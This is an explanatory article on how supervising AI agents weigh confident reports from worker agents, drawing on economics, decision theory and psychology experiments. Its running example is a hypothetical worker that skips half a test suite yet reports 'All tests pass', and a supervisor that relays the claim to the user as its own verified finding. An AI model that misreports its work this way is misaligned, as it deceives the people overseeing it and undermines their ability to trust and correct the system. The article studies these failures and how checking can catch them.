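# Whether supervising AI models over-trust confident reports from worker models

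## Supervisors, workers and the reports between them

A large language model produces text in response to text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools that let it search the web, edit files or run code over many steps. When a task is large, one agent often splits it up, assigns the parts to other agents, and continues from the short accounts they send back. Here, the *supervisor* is the agent that assigns the work and decides whether to accept it (an orchestrator, lead or main agent in products). The *worker*, or subagent in most products, is the agent that does an assigned part. Both words also cover people, since human organisations had the same difficulty long before language models existed. The worker's *report* is its own account of what it did and found, as distinct from the work itself.

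The question is whether supervising models believe confident reports more than they should. Here, a supervisor "believes" a claim if it acts as though the claim were true, regardless of what goes on inside the model.

Companies that make AI agents already use them in large numbers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own use in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Drawing on that post, Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. These are agents of all kinds, so the number of supervisor-worker pairs among them is unknown. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records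 of the agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human, so people evidently look at very little of what the agents do.

### One task, from brief to decision

Suppose a user asks a supervisor to fix a fault in some software. The supervisor makes the fix and now wants to know whether it broke anything else. The project comes with 40 automated tests, small programs that each try out one part of the code and either pass or fail. Their output is long and mostly dull, so the supervisor hands the job to a worker. (A test-running worker is one of the examples in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for a kit with which developers build agents on Claude.)

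The supervisor first writes a *brief* telling the worker to run the whole test suite and report any failures. The brief matters because a new worker normally starts without the supervisor's conversation or earlier results. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long web-research tasks. Workers whose briefs lacked detail tended to search aimlessly or look up facts the supervisor had already confirmed, so the supervisor must explain why the subtask matters, what it has established so far, what remains uncertain, and which directions it has tried or ruled out.

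The worker then acts in its own *context*, the running text that a model reads at each step. The first twenty tests pass, but the next one hangs. The worker restarts it twice without success, skips it and the nineteen after it, and writes back, "All tests pass."

Lan and colleagues set the same cycle out in notation, which makes one feature of it easy to see. At each step *t* the supervisor produces a thought $\tau_t$ and an action $a_t$, and receives an observation $o_t$. If the action is a web search, the observation is the list of results. Delegation is just another action. It sends a brief *b* and sets off a separate sequence of thoughts, actions and observations on the worker's side, which ends in a report *r*. In outline:

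$$b \longrightarrow \text{the worker's steps } 1, 2, \ldots, n \longrightarrow r$$

What the supervisor gets back is

$$o_t = r$$

and everything between *b* and *r* drops out. The report arrives in the slot where a page of search results or the output of a program would otherwise stand. But the output of a test program is evidence about the software, while "All tests pass" is one model's testimony about that evidence, and a supervisor that treats the two alike has already made a mistake.

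A supervisor that receives a report can accept it, check it, or send the work back. *Checking* means looking at evidence other than the worker's word, such as the test log, the files, the original source, or a fresh run of the tests. If the supervisor sends the work back, a worker in Anthropic's system can usually resume with its full history of tool calls and reasoning, though two of the built-in kinds of worker are single-use. Asking the worker "are you sure?" does not count as checking, because the answer is still only the worker's word. Asking it to "paste the last lines of the log" at least requests evidence, though the worker still controls what it pastes.

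### What the supervisor never sees

In the example, the supervisor never sees the hang, the two restarts, or the decision to skip half of the suite. If the worker's reasoning at that point included a doubt ("the rest probably pass too"), the supervisor doesn't see that either.

Developers build the systems this way because a model's context has a fixed maximum size. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends a worker for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents. Lan and colleagues describe multi-step information gathering as "token-expensive but cognitively shallow" (a token is a word or a piece of a word), since it can take many turns to find a single fact. Their supervisor has room for 128,000 tokens and each worker for 64,000, so two workers' complete records could fill the supervisor's context. A supervisor that reread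 everything its workers had read would lose most of the benefit of delegating, so any checking has to be selective.

The supervising model ordinarily has only the worker's last message, but Anthropic's kit stores each worker's transcript in a separate file that remains after the run. A developer's program can also follow a worker's messages as they appear. A person who suspects a problem can therefore usually go back and find the hang.

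The supervisor learns some facts about the run from sources other than the worker's report. When a worker hits a developer's limit on its number of turns, recent versions of Claude Code, the Anthropic software that runs these agents, mark its output as partial. If an error such as a rate limit ends the run early, the software never delivers that error as the worker's result. It also scans the final message for text that imitates system instructions and might hijack the supervisor, and disarms or flags that text without rewording the rest. These protections are useful, but they don't check whether the report's claims are true. The worker that skipped twenty tests stopped on its own and wrote an ordinary closing message, so no marker would appear. In SearchSwarm, a report can also rest on incomplete work because when a worker runs out of context, the system goes back one round and forces it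 to give a final answer with whatever it has.

### Confidence and over-trust in the example

*Confidence* is how much certainty a report expresses, explicitly or through its tone, regardless of its accuracy. "All tests pass" is a very confident report, even without a number or a word like "certainly", because it is a flat statement with no reservations. A worker could report the same work less confidently as "the 20 tests I ran pass; one hung and I skipped the rest".

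*Calibration* is how closely a worker's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. If a worker marks a hundred claims "90% sure" and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A single false report is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated worker is wrong on about one in ten such claims. Claims without a stated confidence level are harder to score, because someone first has to decide how much confidence they express. A *track record* is a record of how often a given worker's past reports proved true. It can help a supervisor even if the worker never expresses doubt.

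A supervisor *over-trusts* a report when it accepts the report unchecked even though the expected harm from an error outweighs the effort of checking, or when it accepts the report against evidence it already has. In the first sense, accepting "All tests pass" on the worker's word is probably over-trust if rerunning the tests takes a minute and the software handles customers' payments, but probably not if the software is a script that the user will run once and delete. In the second sense, it would be over-trust to accept the same report if the worker had pasted in a log that ended at test 20 of 40, because the supervisor would only have to read the log to check the claim.

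The definition concerns the supervisor's decision at the time it is made, regardless of the outcome. Even if the twenty skipped tests would all have passed, making "All tests pass" true by accident, the supervisor with the payment software would still have over-trusted. This matters for training supervisors. Lan and colleagues built their training data from recorded runs and kept only the supervisor runs that ended in a correct answer. That filter removes runs in which a supervisor accepted a false report and got the answer wrong, but it keeps runs in which the supervisor accepted a report without checking and the report happened to be right.

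### Three failures that can look like one

When the user finally gets a wrong answer, up to three things have gone wrong, and they call for different repairs.

The report may be false. This is the worker's failure, even if it didn't intend to deceive, because it may have misread a log or lost track of what it had skipped. When a worker claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows that it has not, the claim is a *false success*. The worker in the example made one, because it was supposed to run 40 tests and the log shows 20. How often AI workers make such claims can be measured separately from anything the supervisor does.

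A supervisor that believes the report may pass wrong or incomplete work as good, which is called a *false acceptance*. This can happen without over-trust, since a supervisor that sensibly checks only a sample of the work will still miss some errors.

Lastly, the supervisor may pass the claim on as its own finding. The user reads "I fixed the fault and all 40 tests pass", with no mention of the worker. The worker never gave the number 40, and adding it makes the claim sound better founded. Anthropic's documentation notes that a supervisor may summarise a worker's report, and that a developer who wants the user to see the worker's words unaltered should write that into the instructions. A supervisor could believe the report and still avoid this failure by writing that a worker reported all tests passing and that the supervisor has not rerun them, so that the user knows what the claim rests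 on. The source of a claim is easier to lose when there are more layers of workers. Claude Code by default allows three layers below the main agent, so a claim from the bottom layer can go through two intermediate reports before the main agent reads it, and each retelling may drop a reservation.

Lan and colleagues argue that errors "propagate and accumulate" when supervisors trust reports without scrutiny. They would have workers attach a source address to every important conclusion, because otherwise the supervisor cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. A citation makes a finding quicker to check, though somebody still has to open the page. The researchers discarded some training samples for citing sources that did not exist, so the references in a report can be invented too.

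A score for final answers combines all of this. SearchSwarm's trained model scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, while the model it started from scored 43.4% without any such management of its context. That is a large gain for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show how many worker reports were false or how many of those the supervisor caught. Very different supervisors can produce the same total. For example, two hypothetical systems would each get 5 results wrong in every 100 if one supervisor accepted all 5 of the false reports it received and the other caught half of 10.

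### How much checking is enough

A low rate of checking doesn't by itself show that a supervisor over-trusts its workers, because the right amount of oversight depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, lists the task features that should govern oversight. One is verifiability, meaning how difficult and resource-intensive it is to validate the outcome. A mathematical proof that a program can verify needs hardly any trust in the worker, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or resource-intensive supervision. Other features are how serious a failure would be and whether the task's effects can be undone, since a deleted database is harder to reverse than a draft email. The paper also notes that close oversight takes more resources, and that an organisation can relax it for routine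 and less consequential work.

The paper recommends *trust calibration*, meaning that the trust placed in a worker should match its real capabilities. This is a property of the supervisor, separate from the calibration of the worker's own confidence. By this standard, a supervisor that checks 2 reports in 100 from a very reliable worker on low-stakes jobs may be doing fine. Another could check half of its reports and still over-trust, if it checks trivial matters and accepts the claim about the payment software without checking it. The paper offers a framework and no experiment, so it can help researchers decide what to measure but doesn't show how real supervisors behave.

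One thing to measure, besides false acceptances, is the *false rejection*, a correct piece of work that the supervisor refuses. False rejections cost money and time because a worker must redo the job, and the second attempt may be worse than the first. A study that counts only false acceptances will give its best mark to a supervisor that refuses everything. Here are four invented supervisors, each of which receives 100 reports, 20 of them false and 80 true:

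| Supervisor's habit | False acceptances (of 20) | False rejections (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every report | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects every report | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects at random, half the time | about 10 | about 40 |
| Checks 25 reports, finds 10 false and rejects those | 10 | 0 |

The random rejecter and the supervisor that checks a quarter of its reports have the same number of false acceptances. Only the other column shows whether a supervisor can tell good work from bad or simply rejects a lot of reports. Similarly, when someone tests a new instruction such as "be sceptical of your workers", false acceptances may fall simply because the supervisor now rejects more of everything.

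The two counts together show how well a supervisor sorts reports, but not whether confidence affects its decisions. To test that, a researcher has to keep the work the same and change only the wording, so that the supervisor sees "All tests pass" or "the 20 tests I ran pass" with the same files and log. Accepting the confident version more often can be reasonable if the worker's confident reports are true more often than its hesitant ones and the supervisor has no better evidence. The supervisor errs when it gives confidence more weight than the worker's calibration supports. There is reason to expect this error, because Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong.

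## When it is reasonable to accept a report unchecked

How much weight a confident tone deserves depends on how well it separates true reports from false ones. Whether to check also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a report is wrong with probability $p$, an unnoticed error costs $L$, and a check costs $c$ and catches a fraction $d$ of errors. A supervisor that accepts the report unchecked can expect to lose $pL$. If it checks, it pays $c$ whatever happens and still bears the errors that the check misses, so it can expect to lose $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is therefore cheaper on average when

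$$p \times d \times L > c$$

The left-hand side is the gain from checking. Losses and resources spent have to be measured in the same unit, and $L$ should exclude any repair work the supervisor would have to do even if it caught the error. The rule leaves out false rejections. If a check rejects a correct report with probability $f$, and redoing the work takes $R$, the gain shrinks by $(1-p)fR$, which is small as long as checks rarely reject correct reports.

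Suppose workers are right 80% of the time, each unnoticed error does 10 units of harm, and a check catches 90% of errors but takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. Checking a report then prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 units of harm. This outweighs the effort, so a supervisor that hasn't yet taken tone into account should check every report.

### What a confident tone is worth

A confident tone can change that decision if it makes an error sufficiently less likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a confident report is wrong:

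$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{P(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{confident} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong}) + P(\text{confident} \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}$$

Worker A sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 800 are right and 200 are wrong, so 760 right reports and 20 wrong ones sound confident. That means 20 of its 780 confident reports, or 2.6%, are wrong. Checking a confident report gains an average of 0.026 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.23 but uses 1, so accepting it unchecked is reasonable.

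Worker B is right just as often and also sounds confident in 95% of its right answers, but it sounds confident in 75% of its wrong ones too. Of its 910 confident reports, 150 (16.5%) are wrong. Checking one gains 1.48, so the supervisor should check them.

B's reports are true 80% of the time overall and about 84% of the time when they sound confident, so the confident tone adds less than four percentage points. Whether to accept a confident report unchecked depends on how often the worker sounds confident when it is right, divided by how often it sounds confident when it is wrong. This ratio is 9.5 for A and about 1.3 for B, and the break-even ratio in this example is 2. A worker that sounds confident in 95% of its right answers could therefore sound confident in up to 47.5% of its wrong ones before its confident reports needed checking.

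A supervisor seldom knows these percentages. If it has no track record and thinks a report is equally likely to come from A or B, it should expect about 10% of confident reports to be wrong. The gain from checking is then 0.91, slightly too little to justify the check. Accepting the report is the right decision given what the supervisor knows, even though it will miss all of B's confident errors.

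Raising the loss changes the answer for good workers too:

| Loss from an unnoticed error | Gain from checking A's confident report | Gain from checking B's confident report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 7.42 |
| 1,000 | 23.1 | 148 |

If a check still costs 1, the supervisor should check B's confident reports once the loss exceeds about 6.7, and A's once it exceeds about 43. This is why it can accept an excellent worker's report on the throwaway script but should check the same worker's report on the payment software. Cheaper checks lower these thresholds. If rerunning the tests costs 0.1, the supervisor should check A's reports even at a loss of 10.

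### Cheap talk

How often each worker sounds confident was an assumption in the example. But a worker that wants its report accepted has a reason to sound confident whether or not it is right. Economists have a theory of how much a listener can learn from such a speaker. They call a message *cheap talk* if it affects the speaker only through what the listener does next.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm thinks the two equally likely and wants to give her a demanding job only if her ability is high. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she claims high ability either way, so by Bayes' rule the firm should still think high and low ability equally likely.

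Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the cases in between. Their sender knows a number, such as the quality of a piece of work on a scale from 0 to 1. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the number falls in, and under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two parties' interests come closer together. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

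*Lecture 4* from an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple case in which every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the sender wants the receiver to believe a number higher than the truth by a fixed amount $b$. The sender's messages divide the scale into intervals, each longer than the one below it by $4b$. With $b = 0.1$, there is room for only two, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. A supervisor that hears "poor" assumes 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, and one that hears "good" assumes 0.65. A worker whose work rates 0.25 would like the supervisor to believe 0.35. It truthfully reports "poor" because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, no message is informative. The top interval is always the widest, so favourable reports are the vaguest in this model.

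The worst case for a supervisor is a worker that always benefits from having its report accepted, since Wolitzky notes that its messages then carry no information. Asking for a comparison may help. In an example from the same lecture, a seller knows the value of each of two goods and cares only about selling one of them. Saying which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. A supervisor could ask which of two findings has better support, and a worker that benefits equally from the acceptance of either has no reason to lie. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller says.

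AI workers fit the assumption that all messages are equally easy to send, because writing "All tests pass" is no harder for a worker than giving an honest account of the tests it skipped. They fit the assumption that the speaker knows the truth less well. Sally knows her ability, but a worker that misread a log doesn't know its report is wrong, so perfectly aligned interests wouldn't prevent the error. It's also unclear how much a worker chooses its words by predicting what a particular supervisor will believe, since its tone may be a habit from training.

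The theory also assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias and discounts for it correctly, so over-trust cannot occur in these equilibria. The equilibria show what a supervisor could learn from a report, but they don't predict what the supervisor will believe. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a speaker who faces a direct penalty for lying. Honesty training might act like such a penalty, though only on claims that the worker knows to be false. The paper also describes older work on verifiable information, in which a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A log that the worker cannot edit is evidence of this kind. If the worker can easily produce the log and the supervisor always asks for it, the supervisor can treat a missing log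 as a bad sign.

### Costly state verification

A supervisor can also spend resources to find out the truth. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied an arrangement like the one between an investor and a firm whose profits only the firm sees. An audit reveals the profit without error but uses up resources. Before anyone knows the profit, the two sides agree what the firm will pay and when it will be audited. Townsend showed that, if audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like a bond. The firm pays a set amount without an audit unless its profit falls below a threshold, in which case it pays less and is audited.

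In Townsend's model, the investor audits reports of bad results because a dishonest firm would invent them to lower its payment. A firm that reports success pays the full amount, so the investor doesn't need to check. An AI worker that benefits from having its work accepted has a reason to claim success falsely, and no payment backs up a report like "All tests pass". The supervisor should therefore do the reverse of Townsend's investor and aim its checks at claims that would benefit the worker if they were false, which are mostly claims of success.

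Townsend also gave an example with two possible profits in which random audits beat the fixed rule. The threat of an audit can keep the firm honest even if only some reports are audited, and each skipped audit saves money. In an invented example, a worker gains 1 from an undetected false claim and loses 9 from a detected one. If checks always expose false claims, checking slightly more than one report in ten means the worker loses on average by lying.

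Random checks deter false reports only if the worker expects them and wants to avoid the penalty. An AI worker whose run ends with its report may have nothing at stake, unless training has already penalised it for false reports or its reputation follows it to the next task. Even when random checks don't deter false reports, the supervisor can still use them to estimate the error rates and tone percentages in the checking rule.

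The assumption that verification is error-free is reasonable for rerunning a reliable test suite, but less so for checking a long research summary, where the checker can make mistakes. The assumption that both sides fix the rules in advance suits AI systems fairly well. In Townsend's contract the firm has no reason to lie, so an audit only confirms what the investor has already inferred, and an investor free to reconsider would be tempted to skip it. A developer can keep a supervisor from skipping the check by writing it into the program that runs the supervisor.

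### Formal and real authority

A supervisor with many workers may not have enough attention for all the checks it would like to make. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision. In their model a boss has to choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. She learns what they are worth with probability $E$, at a cost $g(E)$ in effort, and her subordinate learns it with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite, worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

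$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

An uninformed supervisor approves whatever her subordinate proposes, because she expects to gain something from it, and choosing for herself without information could be disastrous. The subordinate then has the real authority, even though the supervisor keeps the formal authority.

At that stage, rubber-stamping is the best the boss can do. She can avoid it only by investigating, and in the model she investigates more when the stakes are higher, when her interests and the subordinate's are further apart, or when he is less likely to be informed. With many subordinates, though, paying attention to one makes it harder to pay attention to the next. If the difficulty of giving a little more attention rises in proportion to the total she gives, then a boss with ten subordinates gives each a tenth of the attention she would give to one, holding their own efforts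 fixed. Aghion and Tirole write that a boss in this position "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

Haste has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the project earns nothing until the boss approves it, so every week of investigation costs a week of income. If future income counts the same as present income, she approves on sight when

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \ge hT$$

where $T$ is how long the project could earn money and $h$ is the rate at which her investigation would initially turn up the answer. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, which makes the left-hand side 4, and $h$ is 0.5 a week. She approves a six-week project at once, because $hT$ is 3, but investigates a ten-week one, where it is 5. This is the checking rule again, with lost time as the cost of a check.

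Much of this fits an AI supervisor, which has the final say but sees little of the work and has limited room to check it. But the model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because a bad project could hurt him too. An AI worker may have no such reason to admit ignorance, and SearchSwarm makes its workers answer even when they run out of context. An uninformed guess can then look to the supervisor like an informed proposal, which makes rubber-stamping riskier than it is in the model.

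In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloading the boss also has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to be left alone has more reason to investigate. They conclude that the best organisations always run with some overload. This depends on the subordinate gaining something when he gets his way. I know of no equivalent incentive for an AI worker that neither detects nor responds to its supervisor's workload, and without one, overload only reduces the supervisor's control.

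### Uneven catch rates

The checking rule uses a single number for the share of errors that a check catches. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a theoretical framework tested mainly in simulations, shows how this share affects the accuracy of the finished work. If workers are right 80% of the time and the supervisor reviews everything with a 90% catch rate, the delivered work is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of the time. This pairing therefore cannot reach 99%, however the supervisor schedules its checks. To deliver 95%, a supervisor that picks reports at random would have to review 0.15 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 83%, of them.

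These sums work only if the catch rate applies to the errors at hand. Suppose a supervisor is strict about formatting and lenient about payments:

| Area | Wrong reports | Caught | Loss per missed error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 800 | 780 | 2 | 40 |
| Payments | 200 | 120 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | | 4,040 |

The supervisor's average catch rate is 90%. A supervisor that caught 90% in each area would have the same average but lose only 1,160. The average also depends on the mix of work. If half the errors came from payments, the first supervisor would catch 79% overall without changing its behaviour.

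A supervisor may be lenient because of a report's tone as well as its subject. Suppose a supervisor accepts every confident report and checks every hesitant one, using the 90% check from the earlier example. It catches 162 of worker A's 200 errors, or 81%, because A hesitates over most of them. Worker B reports most of its errors confidently, so the supervisor catches only 45 of B's 200, or 22.5%. A trial that used only workers like A would make this supervisor look more vigilant than it is with workers like B.

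In an area where checks catch very little, a check may not be worth running under the rule even when the report is risky to accept. If a check caught only 10% of B's confident errors, its gain would be 0.16, too little to justify running it, but accepting the report would still carry an expected loss of 1.65. The supervisor needs a better check, or it should do that work itself.

Azevedo describes another problem, which he calls *masking*. A supervisor that judges its workers by the corrected output will see work that is right 98% of the time and may conclude that it can stop checking. If it does, the error rate rises from 2% to 20%. He recommends recording how often the workers were right before any correction and basing their autonomy on that figure. Average quality can also hide failures. In his simulations of a workflow where several branches rely on one shared source, the average hardly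 changed, but quality where the branches met fell by 29% whenever the source failed.

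## Experiments on how people respond to confident advice

Under the checking rule, a supervisor should give a worker's confident tone only as much weight as the worker's calibration supports. Psychologists test how much weight people give confidence by varying how sure a speaker sounds when offering advice or testimony and recording how much participants believe it. The results depend largely on how easily participants can see the speaker's mistakes.

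### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser made moderate, reasonably well-calibrated forecasts, while the other made more extreme forecasts and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

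Price and Stone explain this with a *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. An adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third experiment, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made, although forecasts of 70% and 95% that a stock will rise both count as correct calls if it does.

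Preferring the more confident adviser can be harmless when only the prediction matters, but a supervisor deciding what to check also needs the stated confidence to be accurate. Suppose two advisers both predict that the same ten stocks will rise, one with 70% confidence each time and the other with 95%, and seven do. An investor who only wants to know which way to bet does equally well with either. With the costs from the earlier example, someone who believes the 95% and is deciding whether to check a prediction expects the check to gain only 0.45, less than the 1 it costs, and skips it. At the real error rate of 30%, the check would have gained 2.7.

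It isn't clear that careful thinkers resist the heuristic. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who scored higher on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard, liked the overconfident adviser more. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports the opposite for reflective thinkers, who saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed very certain. Need for cognition and reflective thinking may not be the same trait. In the later work, advisers could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next. Varied confidence is a sensible cue up to a point, because a worker that sounds equally sure of everything doesn't help its supervisor decide what to check, but a worker could also vary its tone at random.

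### Judges and advisers

Researchers often study advice with a *judge-advisor* set-up, in which an adviser recommends an answer but the judge makes the decision. The judge usually answers alone first, so the researchers can see how much the advice changes the answer. Like a supervisor, the judge decides but depends on what somebody else knows.

Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) used this set-up with advisers who expressed whatever confidence they felt, and found that the more confident ones were more persuasive. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out why this result is hard to interpret. Confidence and accuracy were correlated in those experiments, so the judges may have been right to listen to the confident advisers. The advisers also earned a reward when the judge was correct, and both sides knew it, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating, like Farrell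 and Rabin's job applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong job. To learn whether people discount uninformative confidence, researchers have to set an adviser's confidence and accuracy separately.

### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, used fictional witnesses and found that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. Both of their experiments used college students, and the second had 103 participants. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, a confident witness and an unsure one gave conflicting testimony about a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found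 the unsure one more credible.

The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed how reliable each witness's confidence was. The same reasoning applies to workers A and B from the earlier example, which are equally accurate but sound confident in 10% and 75% of their wrong answers. If a supervisor is equally likely to have A or B, a confident error raises the probability of B to 0.75/0.85, or about 88%, while a hesitant error lowers it to 0.25/1.15, or about 22%. So it is reasonable to punish confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones, as the participants did.

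In a 2008 follow-up, again with two opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments in which adults and children aged five and six all used accuracy and confidence to judge a speaker, but only the adults marked speakers down for poor calibration.

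Participants in the witness experiments had an easier task than a supervising model, though, because the experimenters told them about the errors. A supervisor that accepts "All tests pass" may never learn that half the tests didn't run, and would then have no reason to trust the worker less.

### What happens when accuracy is hidden or costs something to see

Sah and colleagues tested this directly by changing how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They could put all their probability on one ten-pound band between 90 and 230 pounds or spread it over several. They then got advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs", and could revise their guess. The researchers told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Accurate guesses earned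 lottery tickets for a $100 prize.

In reality, the researchers had written the advice. Some participants got an adviser who was right about the first five photographs, and others got one who missed by two to four bands each time. Independently of this, half the advisers claimed about 95% confidence on average and half about 30%. To see how much the advice moved people, the researchers used the *weight of advice*:

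$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Somebody who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs. For the first five photographs, they learned the true weight right after their final guess. They rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible, at 2.23 on average, compared with 2.84 for hesitant advisers who were equally wrong. Among accurate advisers, confident ones were rated slightly higher than hesitant ones, at 4.00 compared with 3.67. But advisers' confidence had no significant effect on how far participants followed their advice. Participants gave a weight of 0.84 to advice from accurate advisers and 0.54 to advice from inaccurate ones. A weight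 of 0.54 is high for advisers who had been wrong five times in a row, though this may be partly because the advisers supposedly had a better view of the person.

The second study had 377 participants and five photographs. Some learned after each one how close the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. The average weight of advice was:

| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
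|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When people had no information about a confident adviser's accuracy, they moved almost all the way to the adviser's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They gave these advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 that confident advisers earned when participants could see that they were right. Yet they followed the unproven advisers as closely as the proven ones. Asking a supervising model how much it trusts a worker could therefore miss over-trust that shows up in which reports it accepts.

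When people had to give up a ticket to get the information, they did so only about 22% of the time. This doesn't prove that they checked too little. A photograph could earn them at most two tickets, and the information arrived after their final guess, so it could only help with later photographs. On the last photograph, it couldn't help with the task at all.

People with a hesitant adviser bought information 1.58 times on average, and people with a confident one 0.63 times. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought. Those who never bought gave the confident adviser's advice a weight of 0.83 and the hesitant adviser's 0.42. Buyers gave the two almost identical weights, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

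A confident tone therefore made people believe the advice more and made them less likely to check it. Both effects help a worker get its report accepted. They also make a supervisor least likely to notice a worker's confident mistakes, which would do the most to change the supervisor's trust in that worker.

### How an adviser differs from a subordinate

These advisers were strangers, mostly fictional, and participants dealt with them briefly. Participants also had little to lose, since a bad guess only reduced their chance of winning $100. A supervisor responsible for payment software has a much stronger reason to check. But a supervisor with hundreds of reports may have less attention to spare for each one than a participant looking at five photographs.

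Participants also had no authority over the advisers. They hadn't assigned the work and couldn't ask for the full-body picture. Sah and colleagues let them buy a verdict on the adviser after the decision, while a supervisor can often inspect the evidence before deciding. That should make over-trust easier to avoid, if the supervisor does inspect it. A manager who has worked with an employee for years may also have learned when to believe their confidence, and the employee may risk losing their job.

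A supervising model is probably more vulnerable to confident advice than the participants in Sah's experiments were. The participants made their own guess first, so they could notice when advice was surprising. A supervisor that delegates a test run usually has no result of its own to compare with the worker's report.

### Confidence labels on AI answers

People who review an AI system's answers are closer to a supervisor's position, though most of them haven't used the system before. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw an AI suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script written by the researchers. It was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still better than most people, since participants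 in a pilot study got only about 26% right.

On eight puzzles the label fitted the suggestion, meaning that the script was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these. On seven others the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. (The remaining five had medium confidence.)

Fregosi and colleagues describe this as the benefit of well-calibrated confidence and suggest that people may have sensed when a label was off. A simpler explanation is that people followed suggestions marked "high" and ignored those marked "low". They would then do well when the labels fit and badly when the labels misled, without sensing anything. Participants' usefulness ratings support this explanation better. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence suggestions 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, a larger gap than between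 suggestions with fitting labels (2.21) and misleading ones (2.09).

The researchers also measured *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. For cases in which a participant started with the right answer and the scripted suggestion was wrong, they compared the odds of giving up the right answer with the odds of keeping it. The ratio was 0.14 for low-confidence suggestions and 0.46 for high-confidence ones. A high-confidence label made people more likely to abandon a right answer, but both ratios were below 1, so people still kept it more often than not.

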